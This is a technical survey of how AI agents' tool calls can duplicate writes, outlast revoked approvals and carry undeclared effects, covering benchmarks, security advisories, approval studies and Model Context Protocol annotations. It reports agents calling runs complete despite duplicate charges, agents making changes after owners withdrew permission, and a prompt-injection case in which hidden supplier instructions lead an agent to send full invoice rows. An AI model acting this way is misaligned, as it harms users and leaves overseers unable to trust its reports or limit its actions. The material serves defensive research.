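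For the third group, two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible updates without seeing each other's. Which update survives may depend on which arrives last. The order would not matter if the updates commuted. Two calls a and b commute in state s if T(T(s, a), b) = T(T(s, b), a), meaning that either order produces the same state. Adding €10 and adding €5 to a balance commute, though neither is idempotent, while setting a theme to dark is idempotent but doesn't commute with setting it to light. A tool's designer can state whether a single call is idempotent, but commutativity is a property of a pair of calls and often depends on the state too.

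Trofimov and Novikov argue that careful software around the model can't exclude all eight anomalies by itself. After an unknown outcome, repeating the action risks a duplicate, carrying on risks a missing effect, reversing it risks an orphaned compensation, and giving up without reversing it risks residue. Waiting avoids the choice but leaves the task unfinished. The service therefore has to provide support, for example by accepting a key or reporting the outcome. A similar problem arises with several irreversible actions at different services, because a crash between two of them can leave a half-finished result. To rule this out, the services would need a way to prepare first and then commit together. Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs of these limits to future work. None of the capabilities they call for fits fully into the standard annotations of Model Context Protocol tools.

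### How often agents duplicate a write

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which Kovalenko and Redchych cite, reports that agents running leading models duplicate the write 56% to 74% of the time when a request is delayed or arrives twice. The two percentages are for different faults. When the network delivers a single request twice, the write can be duplicated even if the agent repeats nothing.

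Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and ran nine models on tasks that asked for every action to happen exactly once. A ledger recorded each effect. A duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it, since a refunded double charge was still a charge. For the six strongest models the results were:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
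|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported a server error | An error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds after the request | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strong models nearly always handle the lost payment confirmation correctly, because they check before they retry. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of those runs. These rates are much lower than one might expect from Wang's results, probably because Li's agents could usually look up earlier writes and had an explicit instruction to act once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a check can resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

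An agent that checks for a write before retrying can still duplicate it if the original request is delayed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement to LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original request then took effect, so the announcement appeared twice. When GPT-6 Astra met the same fault in the same task, it asked a human operator instead of guessing, and the announcement appeared once. Across all runs with delayed requests, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of writes, the lowest rate of any model, while Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%.

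All six models scored 74% or 75% on double delivery, which suggests that the 74% figure depends mainly on how many of the simulated writes accepted a key or were idempotent, and little on the model.

### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a write isn't idempotent and accepts no key, and an agent's policy always completes the task within time T of the timeout if the original request never arrives. The policy must therefore resend the request before T is up. If the original is instead delayed by more than T plus the time a finished write takes to show up in a lookup, the agent sees the same thing until T as in the first case, so it still resends the request. The original then takes effect as well.

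The argument fails if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can wait that long before it checks. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds got 99% of runs right, compared with 39% without waiting. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted an idempotency key, 92% of runs with those delays were right, and the average run took less than a minute.

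Although keys were optional, the agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the overall share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. For delayed requests, Li found no duplicates in the 432 cases where an agent retried with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had made up a new key for the retry. A harness could prevent both errors by assigning one key to each intended action.

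A lookup that misses recent writes can be worse than none. The strong models duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't look up and 28% to 31% of the ordinary writes they could look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked the operator, who knew the answer. Li tested a protective layer that told the model the layer would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often and retried more. Its duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer also couldn't detect requests in flight.

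A harness can also cause duplicates on its own. Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically. When Li added such retries below the model, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the retry duplicates the write before any error reaches the model. Three commercial and open-source harnesses without this addition performed about as well as a minimal one.

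The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A person reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

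## What an approval covers

A person who approves a tool call decides before it runs, so the decision rests on a description of the call. Suppose the shop's developer sees a prompt to write a dark theme to config/settings.json and clicks "Allow". The developer may have agreed to any of three things:

| What the approval covers | A write falls outside it if |
|---|---|
| The displayed text | The path or the new contents differ from those in the prompt |
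| The file that the path led to at the moment of the click | The path now leads to a different file |
| The change the developer expected | The write changes anything else, such as the blog's theme |

If config/settings.json is a hard link to the common settings, the write matches the displayed text and reaches the same file as before, but it also changes the blog.

Medical ethics has a similar problem. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent doesn't extend to what the description logically implies, what the act causes, or its more specific aspects. Someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also defines consent as agreement to an act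 "under a certain description". Just as Anscombe's man at the pump acted intentionally only under some descriptions, the developer approved a write to the shop's settings but not a change to the blog, even if one write did both.

O'Neill concludes that people consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. A harness that applied this strictly would have to ask for approval of nearly every detail.

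*The Scope of Consent* distinguishes what an act of consent permits from what the person had in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether the permission depends on the person's intentions, on what they communicated, or on the evidence others have of what they want. A harness can't inspect intentions, only the prompt, the click and whatever it recorded about the state at that moment. Its designer has to choose which of these must still match when the call runs.

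*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses the term "stale consent" for cases where an approved call has a different effect from the one the person approved. In four simulated settings, language models made 1,377 valid proposals. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of them. Looking up what each argument refers to and showing the person the result was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it failed when a reference later moved or the service filled in default values. Approving the effect seen in a trial run, then checking it again just before the real run, let no unsafe effects through. The 7.8% figure depends heavily on the interface, since tools that look up references at the last moment created far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that take concrete values.

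### Seventeen security advisories

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, looked for such failures in the published security advisories of three agent products: OpenClaw, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. An advisory counted if it named a version with a fix, an approval (or a standing rule or owner's policy), and a lasting effect that the approval didn't cover. Santos-Grueiro set these rules before reading the advisories. They exclude mistakes in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and effects with no approval at all. Seventeen advisories qualified, and Santos-Grueiro left out four more because they were open to dispute.

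In twelve of the seventeen, nothing changed between the approval and the action. The product simply did something other than what the person had approved:

| What differed from the approval | Advisories |
|---|---|
| The program or its arguments | 4 |
| The folder or machine | 4 |
| Arguments that the prompt hadn't shown | 2 |
| The environment variables | 1 |
| The version of a plug-in | 1 |

In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something relevant had changed, which was a script's contents, the program that a command name led to, a symbolic link, a configuration entry or the owner's policy. The vendors classified four of these five, but none of the twelve, as time-of-check to time-of-use races. In the twelve, the approval was still in force at the last moment, so checking that again would not have prevented them, and the products needed to compare the approval with the action.

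These counts are little evidence of how common such failures are, because thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and vendors may differ in how readily they publish. Most of the fixes check one fact each, but OpenClaw now ties an approved command to several: its exact form, the working directory, the environment variables and the contents of the files it names. If any of these has changed when the command is about to run, OpenClaw refuses it. It also refuses shell commands for which it can't establish these facts, so some harmless commands won't run even if the owner would approve them.

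### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule, commit-time authorization. A service may apply a change only if, at the moment it does so, at least one complete justification supports exactly that change. A justification has five parts. In the paper's running example, an agent wants to set the status of ticket 42 in a support system:

| Part | What it establishes | For ticket 42 |
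|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this change has done so, and the approval is still in force | Approval 3 |
| Premises | The facts that the approval relied on are still true | The ticket is at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to finish first have finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The requested change is the approved one | The ticket, operation and content match |
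| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the route by which the agent is acting | No separate condition |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three parts apply only where they matter.

Let s be the state when the service is about to act, u the exact change requested, and J a justification with grant g, premises P, dependencies D, binding b and eligibility e. In slightly simplified form:

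Valid(s, u, J) = Live(s, g, u) and Current(s, P) and Ready(s, D) and Bound(b, u) and Eligible(s, e) and Coherent(J).

Coherent(J) means that every part was issued for the same justification J. The service may apply u if at least one J is valid. It also checks that each part comes from a source it trusts for that part, so the agent can't write its own approval.

The change u consists of a target, an operation and its content, so it is narrower than an effect in the sense of T(s, c), which includes everything that follows from the call. A justification for writing a dark theme to the shop's settings covers the write, but not the result that a customer then can't read the page. An owner who cares about a further consequence has to add a premise about it, such as "no other project uses this file".

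The binding covers what the request states, and the premises cover what the approver took for granted. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* similarly distinguishes limiting what one's consent covers from making the consent itself conditional. "You may change ticket 42" sets a limit, so the approval never applied to ticket 99. "You may change it if nobody has edited it since I looked" sets a condition, and if someone has edited the ticket, the approval permits nothing.

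Standing rules such as "always allow" can also serve as grants if the software recorded the rule's scope and checks each change against it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI can directly ask the user to extend what the agent may reach, instead of asking for approval of one action. In the agent framework LangChain, the user can edit a call's arguments before approving it, so the binding must use the edited call, not the one the model wrote.

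### Why two approvals can't be combined

Suppose someone gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. A colleague then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 but then withdraws it. Approval 3 stays in force because nobody thought to cancel it.

A service that checks each part separately would find an approval in force (number 3) and a premise that matches the current version (from number 4's justification). Both are genuine, but no approval in force covers a change to version 8. The person who gave approval 3 was looking at an older ticket, and the person who gave approval 4 has withdrawn it.

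| Ticket version now | Approval 3, for version 7 | Approval 4, for version 8 | May the agent change the ticket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | In force | Not yet given | Yes, under approval 3 |
| 7 | Withdrawn | Not yet given | No, although the version is unchanged |
| 8 | In force | Withdrawn | No |
| 8 | Withdrawn | In force | Yes, under approval 4 |

Commit-time authorization requires a single justification whose parts are all valid. Checking each part separately is weaker because the valid parts can come from different justifications. To enforce the stronger requirement, each service signs its part together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the protected service rejects any combination of parts from different justifications.

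Santos-Grueiro shows this failure only in constructed cases, and none of the seventeen advisories involved it. It could still happen without an attacker if one service stores approvals, another stores tickets, and other software collects whatever is current from each.

Like other version checks, this one can be too strict. In one test, each of the five models asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and both changes were approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. A person who approved both together presumably expected one to follow the other.

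### Enforcement and what the proofs assume

An early check isn't enough, because an owner may withdraw an approval just afterwards. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, selects a complete justification in advance, and the service that holds the data checks it again in the same indivisible step as the write. In tests that kept approvals and tickets in separate services, checking only the ticket's version let through all 30 changes whose approval had been withdrawn. CommitGate stopped all 30, and in timing tests it added less than a millisecond on average to a process that takes roughly 50 milliseconds.

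In that arrangement, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact change, once, within a short time. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation goes out, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. A shorter reservation leaves less time for the agent to act after a withdrawal, but is more likely to expire before the agent uses it. In one desktop test with sixteen workers in a single program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds.

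An agent that retries an action may use an ordinary approval twice, and commit-time authorization doesn't by itself prevent this. An owner who approves one €40 charge must therefore also mark that approval as usable only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes approvals single-use by default. Each approval lists the objects to change, the permitted changes and what must stay the same, and the software marks it as used before the action begins. If the system then crashes, the approval can't be used again, which prevents a second charge but may mean the first is never made.

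Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that each change the protected service applies has a complete, valid justification at that moment. If the policy requires a premise, the approval was also given at the current version. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every protected change goes through the service | An agent with another route to the data avoids the check |
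| The check and the write are one step | An owner withdraws approval between them |
| The policy lists every relevant fact | The service allows a change that the owner would have refused |
| The services that issue the parts are honest and never reuse an identifier | A mixture of two approvals passes |
| The clocks of separate services agree within a known margin | A reservation lasts longer than it should |

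They also assume that nobody can forge the signatures, and they don't cover crash recovery or whether the program code matches the proved model.

A payment company can probably satisfy the first assumption, because every charge goes through its own service. The assumption is much harder to satisfy for a coding agent with a general shell tool, because the agent can use the shell to bypass any gate placed only on the file-writing tools.

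The requirement to list every relevant fact can't be fully met, because no list of conditions is ever complete (the qualification problem). In fourteen of the seventeen advisories, the fix checks something every commit-time policy must include anyway. In the other three, the policy's writer would have had to think of the fact beforehand: a script's contents, the program a name leads to, or the target of a link. Listing too much can also cause unnecessary refusals. When Santos-Grueiro's tests tied approval to the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read caused 16 refusals across the five models. When sixteen workers tried to change one ticket at the same time, only one succeeded, because its write made the other fifteen approvals out of date.

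### When an owner withdraws permission during a task

Someone might hope that a capable model would notice that its permission had gone and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 synthetic tasks, in which agents made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, an owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Each model had 36 such runs with no signal, 36 with a factual notice of the change, and 36 with a tool for looking up the current status. In these runs the services themselves did not check authority. The table shows how many tasks ended in an unauthorised change:

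| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

The high numbers in the "No signal" column are partly due to the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so completing the task was always unauthorised. In the other 14 runs, an ordinary lookup would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorised changes and Sonnet made 9.

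GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet got different results with the status tool largely because GPT-5.6 Sol used it more often. It looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. A notice worked better because the agent didn't have to check the status itself, but a notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

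A second set of runs used services that did check authority. The agents made no unauthorised changes, which was guaranteed because the services and the scoring applied the same rule. These runs are more useful for showing what the agents did after a refusal. In 42 of 108 runs there was a permitted way forward, such as renewing a lapsed condition. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them and Sonnet in 16.

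In a more realistic test, agents fixed bugs in real software and published the result. After an agent had read the approval to publish to production, the owner silently withdrew it. With a check on only the code's version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests every time. When the check also covered the approval, they never published to production. In 11 of those 12 runs they published to a staging site (a trial copy), which had its own approval and was the fallback named in the instructions.

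LangChain's approval step pauses a call while a person decides, then runs it without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs where an owner made a relevant change during the pause, all 28 waiting writes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so only the surrounding software could have stopped the writes.

Ordinary measures of success can also miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for customer-service agents. When the permission was revoked just before the change, four of the five models still made the change in every run. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

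### What people read before they approve

An approval means little if the person didn't read the prompt, however exactly the software ties that approval to a change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these prompts with a classifier.

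*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Only 31.8% reported checking which file a request names, and 25.2% reported focusing on the command or title. If someone looks only at the title, their approval can hardly cover the arguments.

Developers who review code carefully don't reliably review actions carefully either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%. Developers who inspect line-by-line changes in the code did better on four types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't establish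 why, but this result fits the idea that people review more carefully when they have something concrete to look at.

Many approval prompts don't describe an action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. These prompts showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not what it would do to the files.

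In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better description changes what people approve. In their main example, a user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

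Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

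Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Volunteers who saw the log also reported a much heavier workload than those who saw only a short description. O'Neill similarly argued that in medicine, more information and fine print can leave people less able to judge what they are agreeing to.

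People approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the consequence stated. The statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that produces these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning about the rest.

Sometimes a user gives approval in a conversation rather than through a prompt. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of guardrails with proofs in Lean, ties each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource, the version of the state and the details the user saw. Its proofs start from a completed record of consent and don't cover how to produce that record from a conversation. If an agent proposes two refunds and the customer's manager replies "fine, go ahead", something outside the proofs has to decide which refund the manager meant.

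## Tools that declare their effects

A harness can include a tool call's consequence in an approval prompt only if it can work out that consequence. One proposal is to attach a statement of effects to each tool, which the harness can read before any call runs.

### Effects in programming languages

In many programming languages, a function's type specifies what the function receives and returns, but not what it changes along the way. A type-and-effect system adds that information by listing the regions of memory that each piece of code may read or write. Kovalenko and Redchych trace the idea to *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, a 1988 paper by John Lucassen and David Gifford. Three functions for the shop's settings might have these types, where empty brackets mean "nothing":

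```text
count_words : text → number     effects: none
get_theme   : () → text         effects: read settings
set_theme   : text → ()         effects: write settings
```

The compiler finds the effects of a larger function by combining those of its parts. A function that calls get_theme and then set_theme both reads and writes settings. Its type includes the write even if it calls set_theme only on Sundays, because the type covers every effect the function might have. The compiler can safely swap two calls to get_theme, but it can't move one past a call to set_theme, since that could change what get_theme returns.

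Effects can also depend on an argument. A function that receives another function and runs it twice has whatever effects that other function has, and a polymorphic system expresses this with a variable, e:

```text
twice : (() → () with effects e) → ()     effects: e
```

The shell command xargs, which runs whatever command it receives, would need a type like this.

In a programming language that tracks effects, the compiler works out a function's effects from its code or checks the programmer's description against the code, so a function that writes settings can't be labeled as having no effects. But an agent's tool usually comes with a description of its effects that nobody has checked.

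### Four hints in the Model Context Protocol

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let a server, the program that offers the tools, attach four yes-or-no annotations to each one. A post on the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) gives their defaults and examples of how a harness might use them:

| Annotation | Question | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation |
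| destructiveHint | Can it do more than add things? | Yes | If yes, warn the user |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties, such as websites? | Yes | If yes, check the output for untrusted content |

A harness should therefore assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

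During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a hint would help a client that couldn't rely on it. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. In the end, the specification called all annotations hints. Its November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to annotations in the July 2026 revision.

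The defaults support Hosmer's view. Each one is the more cautious of the two values, so a hint can only repeat the default or give the harness a reason to take fewer precautions. An untrusted server's hints therefore add no protection if the harness applies the defaults strictly. Harnesses vary in how strictly they apply them, though, and an accurate "destructive" hint could still lead a less strict one to show a useful warning.

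As of March 2026, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov, who catalogued the eight anomalies, also measured how servers fill in these fields. Their snapshot of the protocol's official registry, taken on July 27, 2026, held 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded just over half because those had no network address and examining them would have meant running their code. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the failures were servers they couldn't connect to.

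A single publisher supplied 45% of the 98,291 tools and set all four fields on every one, so they also calculated the results without it:

| Share of tools | All publishers | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No field set | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Destructive hint set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

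Only the destructive hint has a separately reported rate. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a read-only tool, and most of these tools are marked read-only. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher's tools are excluded.

Almost half of the other publishers' tools have no annotations. A harness that strictly applied the defaults would treat them all as destructive, including any that only look something up. The census doesn't show whether the hints are correct, because checking them would require examining or running the tools.

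### What one label can't express

Even complete and accurate hints describe a tool as a whole rather than individual calls. A database tool that runs any query can look up one order or delete them all. According to the Model Context Protocol's programming reference, the destructive hint concerns whether a tool "can perform destructive updates", so the accurate label is "destructive" and the user gets the same warning for both queries. A call-based policy at least receives the arguments of each call.

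Whether write_file is destructive also depends on whether the path already holds a file. A developer could offer a narrower tool, create_file, that writes only if no file exists there. Because create_file checks this when it runs, it can only add files, so the label "non-destructive" would always be accurate. This approach is less practical for a shell, which is useful because it can run almost anything.

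The risk also depends on what else the agent can do. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Someone who plants instructions in the untrusted content can try to make the agent send out the private data. A tool that searches email may be safe in one session and dangerous in another that also includes a tool for posting to websites. A label on the search tool alone can't show this difference, but a harness could detect the combination from the labels on all the tools.

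The group working on annotations for the Model Context Protocol lists as an open question whether to add annotations that change from one call to the next. A draft proposal would add preflight checks, which would presumably let a server describe a particular call before it runs. This description could account for the arguments and the state, but the state might still change before the call runs.

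### Effects and footprints in EffectWorld

EffectWorld, the simulated environment that Kovalenko and Redchych released in October 2026, has tools with more detailed declarations. Its main setting is an office with a calendar, a mailbox, contacts and a task list. Each of its 18 tools has one of four effects, and each effect comes with a rule for the agent:

| Effect | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
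|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Finding events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event or sending an email | Get the user's confirmation |

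Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Under the Model Context Protocol's definition, however, a developer could reasonably call the same action non-destructive, since it only adds a message to a mailbox.

A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent. Each tool also has a footprint, a pattern that names the resources a call reads and writes. The footprint of update_event is that it reads and writes event:{event_id}. Filling in the arguments of a particular call gives the exact resource:

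```text
update_event(event_id = 17)    reads event:17    writes event:17
update_event(event_id = 23)    reads event:23    writes event:23
find_events(...)               reads event:*
```

Two calls conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The two updates touch different events, so the software can run them at the same time. The asterisk matches every event, so find_events conflicts with both updates and its position in the sequence matters. If an update's identifier comes from an earlier call that hasn't run yet, the update's footprint becomes event:*, and the software has to treat it as conflicting with every other call that touches an event.

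Footprints therefore capture effects that vary with the arguments, but not those that vary with the state. A similar footprint for write_file, file:{path}, would give file:config/settings.json in all three states of the settings example. EffectWorld avoids the problem by referring to each event by its identifier. With real files, the harness would have to resolve the path first and build the footprint from the result.

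Kovalenko and Redchych use the declarations to check an agent's work without needing a person or another model to judge the result. A program replays the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the environment and checks that the user confirmed each destructive call, that the agent didn't repeat any non-idempotent write, and that it read the relevant state before each write.

They then trained small models on example solutions. For Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, the results were:

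| Test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 498 | 53% | 99% |
| Held-out set with new kinds of task and irrelevant extra tools | 775 | 52% | 81% |
| Online shop with unseen tools | 547 | 74% | 83% |

The gain on the held-out set was largely limited to the kinds of task used in training. Average success rose from 46% to 99% on those nine kinds, but only from 57% to 60% on the eight new ones. When two contacts had the same name, for instance, the trained model never asked which one the user meant.

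The model's safe handling of effects carried over only partly to the shop. The trained model made fewer unnecessary calls there, but it paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times, up from 7 before training. The first two trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. They also tended to change an order's delivery address without reading the order first.

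The main training data did not include the tools' effects, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask before using tools with particular names. When they added the effects to the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples, unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, and the drop in safety violations was not statistically significant. Two other model families failed in the same way. All the models had about four billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may respond better to declared effects.

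A harness can enforce this rule even if the model hasn't learned it, by refusing to call a tool declared destructive until it has a record of the user's confirmation. The rule then depends on the declaration instead of the model. In EffectWorld, the same researchers built the tools and the declarations, but a real harness often gets both from an unknown third party.

### Finding effects in a tool's code

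At Brown University, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose finding effects by analysing the tool's code. Their main example is a tool whose description says only that it writes content to a file. It also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a service that collects usage statistics. The analysis follows each argument through the code and lists the effects it can reach:

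```text
path     → writes a file
content  → writes a file
content  → sends data over the network
```

They call this list a synopsis. A user working on confidential code might have a policy that allows writes inside the project folder but no network traffic, and the synopsis's last line shows that the tool could violate that policy.

The synopsis alone would block too much, because the analysis considers every path the tool might receive. A tool that can write anywhere fails a policy that allows writes in only one folder, even if the actual call stays inside that folder. Adam and colleagues therefore add a check that runs inside the tool:

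1. The developer wraps each file write or network request in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path or address with limits that the user's software supplies.
2. The analyser checks that the code uses these sandboxes and passes the limits on unchanged, then produces the synopsis.
3. The tool's server sends the synopsis to the harness when they connect.
4. Before each call, the harness compares the synopsis with the current policy. It blocks the call if an unprotected effect could break the policy, and otherwise sends the call with limits for that occasion.
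5. The sandbox stops the write or request if it falls outside those limits.

Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in the programming language Rust and tested it in three scenarios. In one, an agent saves a login key to a project file and adds instructions to the user's shell settings, but may guess the wrong folder. In another, a tool secretly reports usage while the developer works on confidential code. In the last, the agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key. Each scenario had an acceptable and an unacceptable version:

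| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Unacceptable versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a user-requested change to the shell settings because such changes are usually suspicious, but it allowed the secret reporting and the publication of the key. The combined method could tell the cases apart because it received a new policy for each situation.

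Six recorded sessions show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The researchers also assumed a perfect source of policies, one that already had correct information about what the user wanted and whether a file was sensitive. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyze reliably, so the analysis would probably block more harmless calls.

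The analysis also stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. Specifications mined from shell commands could fill part of that gap. The prototype limits website access by domain name, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network without also letting it write them.

If a company keeps a tool's code private, the user's software can't analyse it. In the proposed design, the company runs the analysis itself and sends only the synopsis. Remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies what program a machine is running, would then prove that the server is running the code the company analysed. The researchers describe attestation as necessary for the full system, but their prototype doesn't include it. They don't specify what to do with a tool that comes without a synopsis. Their example policy denies everything it doesn't explicitly allow, and on that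 approach the cautious choice would be to refuse the call.

*ToolGuardian (2026)* gathers evidence another way, by running the tool in a controlled environment with simulated outside services and recording what the tool does. This can reveal network requests, commands and changes that the description omits. But a test run covers only the situations it tries, so ToolGuardian also analyses the source code when it is available.

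Different tools may still describe the same action in different ways. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) maps each call to a shared class of action, so one rule can cover several tools with different names. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, removing this mapping lowered success on ordinary tasks by 34 percentage points. The mapping is itself a kind of declaration, and if it puts a tool in the wrong class, the wrong rules apply.

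### Who has to be trusted

If a declaration lists an effect that a tool doesn't have, the user gets an unnecessary prompt or refusal and can eventually notice the mistake. If it omits an effect, the harness may allow a harmful call without asking, and nobody may notice. Each way of producing a declaration requires the user to trust someone, or something, not to make that second error:

| Source of the declaration | What the user has to trust | How it could omit an effect |
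|---|---|---|
| A hint from the server | The server's operator | The operator lies, or changes the tool and forgets the hint |
| Test runs | The choice of tests | The effect occurs only in an untested situation |
| Code analysis | The analyser, the sandbox library and the attestation | The analyser misses an effect, or the server runs different code |
| A mapping to shared actions | Whoever or whatever assigns the classes | A destructive tool ends up in a harmless class |

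Code analysis protects users against a careless developer without requiring them to trust that developer's description of the tool. It doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the server's machine or operating system, a threat that Adam and colleagues explicitly exclude.

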